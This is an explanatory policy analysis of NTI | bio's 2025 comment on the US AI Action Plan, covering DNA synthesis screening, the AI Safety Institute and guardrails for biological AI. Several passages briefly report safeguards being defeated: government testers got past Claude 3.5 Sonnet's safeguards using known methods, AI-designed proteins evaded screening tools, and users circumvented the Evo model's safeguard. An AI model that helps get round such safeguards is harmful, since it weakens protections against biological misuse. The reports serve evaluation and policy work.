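# NTI | bio's 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan

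## DNA screening and AI testing in the United States before March 2025

NTI | bio is the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit organization. On 14 March 2025 it responded to a White House request for public comments on the AI Action Plan, a planned national strategy for artificial intelligence. NTI | bio made four recommendations, on screening synthetic DNA orders, the US AI Safety Institute, research on safeguards for biological AI, and international leadership. The government already had a screening rule and a safety institute, both from the Biden administration, but the change of president in January had left their future unclear.

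Carter and Teran (2025) write in *Public Comment*, the published text of the submission, that NTI | bio's work on AI and the life sciences began in 2023. That year the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published one report on machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and another on the convergence of AI and biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists both in *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In 2020, NTI had joined the World Economic Forum in calling for a shared international tool for checking DNA orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, launched in 2024, now offers such a tool as free software, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

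### How synthesis screening works

Researchers who need a particular stretch of DNA or RNA can send its sequence to a company, called a provider, that builds the molecule and ships it. The molecules made this way are called synthetic nucleic acids. Providers check orders before shipping them, a step called synthesis screening. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out the procedure.

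When an order arrives, the provider's software compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) with a reference database to find the closest match. The order contains a "sequence of concern" if the closest match for any stretch belongs to a pathogen or toxin that the US government regulates, and that stretch does not also occur in an unregulated organism. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so a customer could easily evade a check of the DNA alone. The software therefore also translates the order into protein sequences in all six possible ways (three reading positions on each of the two strands) and compares those too.

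The provider also verifies the identity of every customer. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider has to establish that the customer has a legitimate use for it, and can ask for the purpose of the work, an institutional affiliation, the name of a biosafety officer, a grant number or a publication record. A flagged order can be legitimate, since developers of diagnostic tests, for example, have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses. If the provider still has doubts after following up, it should refuse the order and contact the FBI. It should keep records of orders with sequences of concern for at least three years.

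Short DNA fragments are hard to screen because they match many harmless organisms by chance. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. In 2024 three researchers found that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply altered DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Epstein and colleagues, who recount both episodes, also write that DNA keeps getting cheaper while expert review of flagged orders does not. A company that screens carefully therefore has higher costs than careless competitors.

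### Why the check sits at the point of synthesis

A genetic sequence stored on a computer can cause infection only after someone turns it into a molecule, and most laboratories do this by ordering synthetic DNA. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without using any live virus. Controls on stored samples therefore do little to stop someone who can make a virus from its sequence.

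AI strengthens the case for screening DNA synthesis orders. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue that generative AI now affects nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, and that synthesis is still the key place to intercept misuse. Screening at this stage is attractive because a provider can check an order without knowing which AI model, if any, helped to write it.

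Some specialists rate the danger lower than others do, because there are other ways to obtain a pathogen and ordering DNA is only the first step of a difficult process that depends on hands-on skill. Benchtop synthesizers pose a different problem because they make DNA or RNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no provider sees the order unless the manufacturer builds a check into the machine.

### From voluntary screening to a funding rule

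Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. In November 2009, five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening sequences and customers, keeping records, and refusing and reporting suspicious orders. HHS issued its first guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal article, identifies it as the first from any national government. The guidance was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA.

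A government advisory board proposed using federal funding to encourage DNA screening in 2006. In 2015, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research institute, observed that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of US customers for double-stranded DNA. Requiring those customers to buy only from companies that screened would give companies a strong reason to do so. Sarah Carter co-wrote that report and, ten years later, NTI | bio's comment.

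HHS replaced its guidance in October 2023. The new version was still voluntary, but it added RNA and single-stranded DNA and extended to benchtop synthesizers, resellers and users. It also covered any sequence known to make an organism more harmful, even if the sequence did not come from a regulated pathogen. Later that month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to make following it a condition of funding.

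The result was OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on 29 April 2024. The obligation fell on the buyer. Laboratories that spent federal life-science money on synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop synthesizers could buy them only from suppliers that followed the Framework. The funders included the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy. To qualify, a supplier had to do six things:

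- declare publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that it followed the Framework
- screen orders for sequences of concern
- verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered such sequences or a benchtop synthesizer
- report orders that looked illegitimate
- keep records for at least three years
- protect its data and systems

OSTP (2024) also scheduled stricter terms for 13 October 2026. From that date, providers were to screen stretches of 50 nucleotides instead of 200 and look for customers who split a dangerous sequence across several orders. Manufacturers were to build screening into benchtop machines. An interagency group would consider updates every two years, or as appropriate.

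The rule was weak on verification. A supplier qualified by its own attestation, and a customer met the rule by finding that statement on the supplier's website or asking for a copy. In September 2024, OSTP began requiring a person with authority to sign the statement and the supplier to renew it each year, but still did not require anyone outside the company to test whether its screening worked. Executive Order 14110 had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, for ways to assess conformity, and the Department of Homeland Security for stress tests. Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had delivered these by the time the order was revoked.

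The rule also did not cover companies or private laboratories spending their own money, so they could buy from any supplier. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that such purchases carry similar risks and that only Congress can properly close the gap. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 large providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

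The purchasing rule was originally due to start in October 2024, but OSTP's September revision gave laboratories a grace period until April 2025. The rule was still about six weeks from taking full effect when NTI | bio wrote its comment in mid-March.

### The AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested AI models. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST in November 2023, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), though Carter and Teran date its creation to early 2024. Its job was to develop the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination among the institutions working on it.

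Like NIST, AISI had no power to regulate. It could not order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so it relied on agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that gave AISI access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

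In an early joint test, AISI and its British counterpart evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The biological part used multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. On most of them, the model scored well below human experts and about level with comparable models. When AISI gave it access to bioinformatics software, its scores rose, sometimes above the experts'. The testers also got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known methods. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the findings as preliminary, but they show that AISI could offer companies an outside check on a model before release.

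AISI was vulnerable because an agency decision had created it and no statute protected it. The Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the department could narrow or abolish it just as easily, and reported that it had only $10 million in authorized funding for fiscal year 2024.

### Two kinds of AI model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a general-purpose model, trained on a broad range of text and able to discuss biology. The fear is that such models might give somebody with harmful intentions and little training the explanations, plans and help with failed experiments that once required a skilled colleague. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a virology troubleshooting test on which Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing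 it, so the test measures only part of the barrier to misuse.

A biological AI tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for public advice from AISI at NIST, gives examples that include tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). These tools can speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but they could also help somebody design a pathogen or toxin that is more harmful than those in nature or that existing defenses would miss. They are most useful to people who already know some biology, so the main concern is how much harm such people could do, whereas the main concern with general-purpose models is how many more people could attempt to cause harm.

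The second worry directly concerns screening, which compares orders with known sequences. In October 2025 a team including scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-designed proteins could evade some screening tools. With the team's software patch, the tools missed only 3% of the malicious orders.

AISI's experiment with bioinformatics software suggests that the two kinds of model can also work together. But methods for testing biological tools were less developed. In its October 2024 request, AISI asked basic questions, such as which evaluation methods existed. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) replied that scrutiny should start with models whose developers claim worrying capabilities, those trained on highly sensitive biological data, and those trained with very large amounts of computing power. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University,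 cautioned that people can cause biological harm without AI, although AI can add to the risk.

### January and February 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance American "AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. Carter and Teran attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but according to the Federal Register notice for the consultation, it was made by Executive Order 14148.

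The revocation did not mention a replacement for the Framework, and OSTP did not withdraw it at once. Still, the order that had called for the Framework was gone, which, as Mehta and Hopkins put it, called its standing into question. Laboratories preparing for the April start date could not be sure that the rule would still be there when it arrived. (In May another executive order required agencies to revise or replace it.)

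AISI's future was also uncertain. Axios reported in late February that the institute's staff were bracing for firings, although sources thought technical employees might be spared (*Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work*, 2025). The institute was still working on national security questions, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte promised to reintroduce a bill that would give the institute a basis in law, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*.

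On 6 February, the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) in the Federal Register on behalf of the White House's OSTP. An agency uses a request for information, or RFI, to invite public comment before it settles a policy. This one asked for the highest-priority policy actions that the plan should contain, with responses due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 15 March. The plan was also meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI companies, and the notice described Executive Order 14110 as such a burden.

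The notice suggested nearly twenty topics, including chips, energy, safety standards, national security and export controls. Biosecurity was not among them, though respondents could raise any relevant AI policy topic. Each respondent could send one response of up to 15 pages, with a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents without attribution.

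## What NTI | bio asked for in March 2025

NTI | bio sent its comment a day before the deadline. Four people signed it (NTI, 2025): Jaime Yassif, the program's vice president; Hayley Severance, its deputy vice president; and two outside consultants, Sarah Carter of Science Policy Consulting and Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions. The comment is about a thousand words long, although the notice allowed 15 pages, with one paragraph for each recommendation.

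NTI | bio gave two general reasons for acting, which were to prevent a biological catastrophe and to keep US industry competitive. AI could speed up work on medicines and vaccines and help detect outbreaks early, but it could also make it more likely that somebody releases a dangerous agent, on purpose or by accident. Carter and Teran also call safeguards "critical to the competitiveness of U.S. industry and products". This argument suited the consultation, because the National Science Foundation's notice named economic competitiveness and national security among the aims of the president's AI policy. However, it is less well supported than the first, because Carter and Teran give no example of a US company that gained or lost business over safeguards.

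### Stronger screening of DNA orders

NTI | bio first recommended that the administration "bolster" the 2024 Framework, the purchasing rule for federally funded laboratories. It asked the administration to support the requirements, improve them and commit to updating them every two years. The Framework already had an interagency group considering updates about that often, so only the commitment was new. Because the order behind the Framework had been revoked, keeping the rule was probably the larger part of the request.

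Carter and Teran argue that synthesis is a "key bottleneck" between a digital design and a physical organism, and that screening matters more as AI improves. They also point out that the Framework built on the industry's voluntary commitments and federal guidance from 2010. That gave the new administration a reason to judge the Framework separately from President Biden's AI order.

NTI | bio did not say which parts of the Framework needed improvement. It mentioned neither benchtop synthesizers, the subject of a 2023 NTI report, nor outside tests of whether a supplier's screening works. It also did not propose extending the rule beyond federally funded buyers. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), a briefing from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the following month, estimated that the federal government funds about 75% of life-science research and urged Congress to extend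 the rule to all buyers. That figure may overstate the protection the Framework offers, since someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant. OSTP had expected only that other research funders might adopt the requirements.

### Is synthesis a bottleneck?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues in detail that it is. Its paper *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. An order for DNA also shows what the customer wants to make, whereas an order for pipettes shows very little. Long, accurate DNA is hard to produce, so only about 200 companies sell it, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

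The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of scientific advisers, supports the basic point that AI design tools do not necessarily make it easier to produce an organism. But the committee described screening as a checkpoint for people who use synthesis services. Screening cannot stop people who already have a pathogen or who modify an organism without ordering DNA. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for viruses that no longer circulate and for newly designed ones.

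Some scientists think that building a virus from DNA is harder than getting the DNA. In Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, an article from about 2023, the virologist Angela Rasmussen doubts that many people have the skill to build a virus from ordered DNA. Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar, calls warnings about deliberate pandemics "unbelievably exaggerated". David Evans, who recreated a relative of the smallpox virus from mail-ordered DNA, says the work took "a tremendous amount of technical skill". These are good reasons to lower one's estimate of the overall danger, but weaker reasons to leave DNA orders unchecked, because guarding one step can be worthwhile even if the next is harder. Rasmussen herself favors screening.

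Rob Carlson, who studies the economics of biotechnology, objects to the policy itself. Carlson (2024), in *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, argues that when many people can make a product, restricting access encourages piracy and makes everyone less secure. He thinks regulators should have to show why DNA would be different. He and IFP disagree largely about the market. If a few companies make nearly all long DNA, evading them is difficult, but if production spreads, Carlson's warning becomes more serious. The present market looks more like IFP's description, but benchtop machines could change that. Yassif told Popular Science that they might greatly widen access, though the technology was still in its infancy. Screening is milder than the prohibitions Carlson has in mind, since legitimate customers still receive their orders.

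IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model an attacker looking for a provider that will fill a dangerous order. In the model, screening by a few companies achieved almost nothing, but the benefits rose quickly once 50–60% of companies screened. IFP recommends a target of 80%. The model assumes that attackers cannot easily tell which companies screen, which may not hold under the Framework because it let suppliers qualify by posting a public statement.

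Nobody knows how far the industry was from that target. By one common estimate, companies outside the industry's screening consortium held about 20% of the world market, but Yassif said of it, "We don't really know, to be honest." The estimate also measures market share, while IFP's measure counts companies, and there could be many small firms that don't screen but sell little. The Framework did have some influence beyond federally funded laboratories. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

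### Does AI make regular updates necessary?

The October 2025 tests of screening software against AI-designed proteins used whole sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four improved tools still worked when an order contained only short pieces of such designs.

The team started with 5,505 sequences for proteins of concern, mostly AI-designed variants, and 1,036 sequences for harmless proteins. It cut them by computer into pieces of eight lengths, from 200 nucleotides down to 25, which gave about 870,000 pieces. Each tool either flagged a piece or cleared it, and a sequence counted as caught if the tool flagged at least one of its pieces. The team scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

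MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of harmless sequences it cleared, and FP is the number it flagged by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a tool that gets everything wrong scores −1. A tool cannot earn a high score by flagging every sequence.

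Two of the four tools performed about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. The Framework had scheduled that stricter length for October 2026. The third tool missed more dangerous sequences as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Other versions of the third and fourth tools did better. Scores at 50 nucleotides still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a provider's protection depended a good deal on which software it chose.

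The results are encouraging, with some qualifications. The team used only AI designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught as whole sequences, so the test measured how much detection suffers when sequences are short, not what share of all AI designs the tools would catch. The team also relied on computer predictions to judge which designs would probably work, and several members work for companies that sell DNA or develop screening software.

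All the tools did worse as designs became less similar to natural proteins. Wittmann and colleagues think current AI models mostly cannot make working proteins different enough to defeat the improved tools, but they expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as the models improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does was not ready for use. Customer checks will still help because they do not depend on recognizing the sequence, but *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 article on function-based screening, warns that they cannot replace sequence checks.

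The case for updating the rules is good, but Carter and Teran give no reason for choosing two years. The software makers improved their tools without waiting for a new federal rule, but an update can raise the minimum for companies that would otherwise keep using weaker tools. The National Academies committee preferred an "if-then" approach, in which the government watches for particular datasets and AI abilities and reassesses the risk when they appear. That could be faster than a fixed schedule. The committee wrote in 2025 that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch, and according to IFP, researchers used an AI model that same year to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

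IFP also argues that AI-assisted evasion is not yet the most urgent problem, because an attacker can order from a company that does not screen. If so, extending the rule to more buyers would have improved safety more in 2025 than promising regular updates.

### A bigger role for the AI Safety Institute

The second recommendation was to "elevate" AISI. Carter and Teran argue that AI companies lack expertise in virology, molecular biology and related fields, and that AISI could bring in specialists to make safety tests meaningful and aim safeguards at the real risks. Companies could then protect their products efficiently and stay competitive. They also stress that AISI did not regulate, a sensible point to make to an administration that objected to burdens on AI companies.

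Some evidence suggests that AI companies benefit from the help of outside biologists. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a virology test from April 2025 on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and other organizations outside the AI companies ran that study, which shows that specialist help need not come from the government. Carter and Teran do not explain what AISI could do that a private group could not.

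The submission also does not define "elevate," which could have meant more money, a higher rank within the Commerce Department, or a basis in law. AISI's staff were expecting firings at the time, so the institute's survival was a more immediate question than its status.

### Guardrails for biological AI

The third recommendation concerned research on guardrails, which are technical or access measures that limit harmful use. NTI | bio wanted them for biological AI tools because future versions might help someone design a pathogen worse than any in history. It also wanted them for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence and which scientists were starting to use in laboratories with advanced robots. An agent might pursue a scientific goal in an unsafe way that nobody predicted, or a user might deliberately give it a harmful task.

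Carter and Teran ask for an "aggressive research agenda" because methods for measuring and limiting these risks were underdeveloped. They also want promising guardrails piloted with the developers. Starting with research is reasonable, since a badly designed restriction could obstruct medical research without stopping misuse. But they do not say who should pay for the research or what developers should do before it produces results.

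CSIS found that only a handful of biological design tools had any safeguards, and that users had already bypassed one of those safeguards, the removal of harmful viral data from the training set of a model called Evo. Many developers of biological tools also publish their models in full, so they cannot control the copies the way a company can block a user of a chatbot it runs on its own servers.

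NTI | bio has worked on a guardrail of its own. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a proof of concept that checks what users submit to an AI tool for designing proteins that bind to other proteins. The proof of concept covers one well-defined use, and NTI presents it as a first step toward safeguards for other biological models. NTI says most users of powerful biological models still encounter no guardrails of any kind.

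### International leadership

Finally, NTI | bio recommended that the United States lead international work on AI safety and synthesis screening. Companies in many countries develop powerful AI models and sell synthetic DNA, so a threat that starts abroad could reach Americans whatever the domestic rules. By IFP's count, only about a quarter of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States, and a third are in China. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

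Carter and Teran add that international action would create a "level playing field" for US firms. This is their most convincing commercial argument. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told Popular Science that companies gain "an unfair competitive advantage" by investing little in security. If foreign companies had to screen too, careful US companies would lose less business to them.

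The same reasoning applies inside the United States, where companies that screened also competed with companies that did not. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) makes this argument for mandatory domestic screening, and cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. NTI | bio applied the argument only to foreign competition. It did not name a forum, agreement or partner country. It also did not mention China, where cooperation would matter most for screening and would probably be hardest to reconcile with a policy of American AI dominance.

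### What NTI | bio left out

NTI | bio did not ask for screening by privately funded buyers or for binding rules on AI models. It proposed no budgets, and no deadlines apart from the two-year cycle. Its requests were this general even though the National Science Foundation had encouraged "concrete AI policy actions" in the consultation notice.

NTI | bio had backed much stronger measures in April 2024, when it joined the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Scowcroft Institute in advising the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which was preparing recommendations for Congress. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) set out the joint position.

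| Subject | Joint response, April 2024 | Comment, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Require all providers to screen and all buyers to use them | Improve the rule for federally funded buyers and update it every two years |
| Highly capable AI models | Require tests for pandemic risks before release, with audits by a government agency | Elevate AISI, which works with companies voluntarily |
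| Biological AI tools | Consider limiting access to those with the most dangerous capabilities | Research guardrails and try them out with developers |
| International work | Consider joining a forum wider than the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | Lead efforts on AI safety and screening |
| Competition | Do not base oversight mainly on comparisons with rival countries | Use safeguards to keep US industry competitive |

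The diagnosis barely changed between the 2024 and 2025 documents. Both treat synthesis as a control point between digital designs and physical organisms, and both call for more biological expertise in AI testing. In 2024 the four organizations warned of a shortage of people able to test leading AI models for biological threats, and suggested that more money for NIST, AISI's parent agency, might help. Their proposals for an international forum and for managing access to biological tools drew on NTI's 2023 report, which Carter and Yassif helped write.

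The larger change was in how much compulsion NTI | bio asked for and the role it gave to competition. Hopkins and colleagues had accepted that the government should follow what rivals were doing, but wanted oversight to aim mainly at protecting the public. In 2025 NTI | bio cited competitiveness alongside safety as a reason for acting. The two positions are compatible but clearly differ in emphasis.

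The new administration's dislike of regulation is an obvious explanation, but there are others. The 2024 response was a joint document, and none of its four named authors signed the 2025 comment, so some of its demands may have mattered more to NTI | bio's partners. The 2024 response also went to a commission that advised Congress and could recommend a law covering every DNA company and buyer, whereas the White House could act quickly mainly through conditions on federal money. Still, NTI | bio did not urge the administration to ask Congress for such a law, though it could have.

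## How far the July 2025 Action Plan matched the four requests

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025, four months after the consultation closed. By then the administration had acted on two of the subjects in NTI | bio's submission. In May President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the screening Framework, and in June the Commerce Department renamed AISI and changed its mandate.

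### The May order on biological research

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Executive Order 14292, 2025) mainly concerns gain-of-function research, which changes a pathogen's properties, for example by making it spread more easily. President Trump signed it on 5 May, about a week after the laboratories' grace period under the 2024 Framework ended. One paragraph gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the Framework. The new version was to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and agencies that fund life-science research had to make sure buyers used suppliers that followed it.

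The order also added penalties. In every life-science grant or contract, compliance would count as material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. An institution that broke the rules could lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties fall on the laboratory that buys the DNA, which cannot easily tell whether a supplier's screening works. To address this, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), submitted in June on behalf of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit public-private partnership, proposed requiring federal grantees, by 1 January 2026, to buy from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their sequence screening.

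The order was weaker than NTI | bio's request on timing, since it called for a review at least every four years and NTI | bio had wanted an update every two. It was stronger on scope, giving OSTP 180 days to write a strategy that would extend screening to research without federal funding, and to draft legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers. NTI | bio had not asked for that in March.

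NTI gave the order a mixed review in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. It welcomed the stronger screening requirements but wanted the administration to "create incentives for compliance", especially if screening was to extend beyond federally funded research. It did not mention the four-year interval. NTI's main concern was the order's pause on gain-of-function research, a term it considered poorly defined. It warned that the pause could halt large areas of US life science, depending on how officials interpreted it.

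### AISI becomes CAISI

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new center would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

Much of CAISI's planned work sounded familiar. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement put new emphasis on assessing rival countries' AI systems for hidden malicious behavior and on representing the United States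 abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for ARI that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. For biological testing, MacKenzie's reading fits the mandate better, because biosecurity is one of only three risks the department listed. But the mandate's word "demonstrable" could matter, because NTI | bio was partly worried about what future models might do, which nobody can demonstrate yet.

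### The plan beside the submission

The Action Plan contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, provides the full text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The last of the plan's several dozen headings, "Invest in Biosecurity", has three recommendations. Other relevant passages are scattered through the plan.

| Request in March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
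|---|---|---|
| Keep and improve the screening rule for federally funded laboratories | Require screening, enforce the requirement and develop data sharing among suppliers | Exceeded |
| Update the rule every two years | No interval | Left out |
| Elevate AISI | CAISI leads tests of the most capable models for national security risks | Largely matched |
| Bring life scientists into AI testing | Work with expert agencies and recruit "leading AI researchers" | Weakened |
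| Research guardrails for biological AI tools and for agents in the life sciences | General research on making AI understandable, controllable and robust | Mostly left out |
| Lead international work on screening | Work with "allies and partners" on adoption, with no agency in charge | Weakened |
| Lead international work on AI safety | Promote governance that favors innovation and counters authoritarian influence | Replaced by another aim |

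The plan's recommendations did not bind anyone. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the plan as an adviser at OSTP, told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it contained "no 'shalls'". The three executive orders President Trump issued alongside it do bind federal agencies, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*. They dealt with political bias in AI, permits for data centers and exports of American AI. None was about biosecurity, so the May order remained the legal basis for the screening requirement.

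### Screening: stronger enforcement, no timetable

The Action Plan's first biosecurity recommendation was to require all institutions that receive federal research funding to use suppliers and synthesis tools with "robust" sequence screening and customer verification. The plan also called for agencies to "create enforcement mechanisms for this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This addressed the main weakness of the 2024 Framework, its reliance on suppliers' own statements. NTI | bio had asked for improvements but had not named this one.

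The plan's wording may also cover more purchases than the earlier Framework, which applied to those made with federal life-science money. A requirement on "all institutions" with federal research funding could cover everything a university orders, including orders a private donor pays for. But the plan does not specify which purchases count, so the requirement could equally cover the same ones as before. It leaves out companies and private laboratories that take no federal research money, and in that respect is narrower than the May order. Ball told Statecraft that the plan's recommendations were meant to be achievable with agencies' existing legal powers and budgets, which may be why the plan does not propose a law covering every buyer.

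The plan is also vague about what enforcement would involve. The penalties in the May order deter laboratories from buying carelessly, but someone still has to identify the suppliers that screen badly. Without tests like those Mackelprang proposed, an agency could punish a laboratory for using a supplier with no statement on its website but miss a supplier whose statement was false.

In the second recommendation, the White House told OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (Hopkins, 2025), written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains the problem of split orders, in which a customer divides a dangerous sequence into fragments and orders each from a different company. No company can see that the fragments belong together,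 so each may ship its part in good faith.

Hopkins proposes that NIST appoint a third party to run a shared database. Suppliers would report suspicious orders to it but could not see one another's customers, which would protect privacy and trade secrets. Hopkins expects Congress would have to fund it. The design matters because the recommendation refers to suspicious customers and does not mention fragments. A shared list of customers whom suppliers have rejected would stop them from trying the next company, but it would not catch a split order from someone with a clean record. Catching that requires comparing the sequences themselves.

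NTI | bio asked for the screening rules to be updated every two years. The May order required updates at least every four years, and the Action Plan set no schedule. The loss is modest if OSTP revises the rules more often, since the order also allows revisions "as appropriate". But a two-year deadline would still have some value because, as Ball told Statecraft, the parts of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines.

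### Testing: a larger role for CAISI

NTI | bio came closest to getting what it wanted on AI testing. The White House acknowledged in the plan that leading AI models could soon create new dangers for the country, including by helping with biological weapons. It recommended that CAISI lead tests for such risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have relevant expertise. This kept the cooperative, non-regulatory approach that Carter and Teran had praised.

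The White House did elevate the institute, if "elevate" meant giving it more responsibility. More than a dozen recommendations assign CAISI tasks, from writing guidance for agencies that test their own AI systems to holding meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. Several of these tasks, such as studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, have little to do with safety in NTI | bio's sense. A small center with so many tasks may have less time for biology, and the plan came with neither new money nor a basis in law. Ball said on a Lawfare podcast that the drafters were not explicitly advocating any reallocation of agency budgets (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025, *Navigating AI Policy*).

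The plan's third biosecurity recommendation asks CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions to build and update "national security-related AI evaluations". It repeats word for word a recommendation from the plan's section on frontier models, so it adds no new task, but placing it under biosecurity makes it hard to argue that biological tests are optional.

Carter and Teran argued that AI companies lacked biologists and that AISI could supply them. The White House gave priority to hiring "leading AI researchers" and relied on other agencies for biology expertise. Hopkins urges agencies to hire people who know both AI and biology. Hopkins also wants CAISI to concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic, since dozens of separate biosecurity tests would be expensive and could draw attention to lesser dangers. That focus makes sense for an organization with limited staff,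 but CAISI would still need someone who knows enough virology to choose the right tests.

### Guardrails: general research and more biological data

The plan includes a research program on AI safety problems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program would cover interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control systems, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The White House justified the program by citing defense and other uses "where lives are at stake", without mentioning biological misuse.

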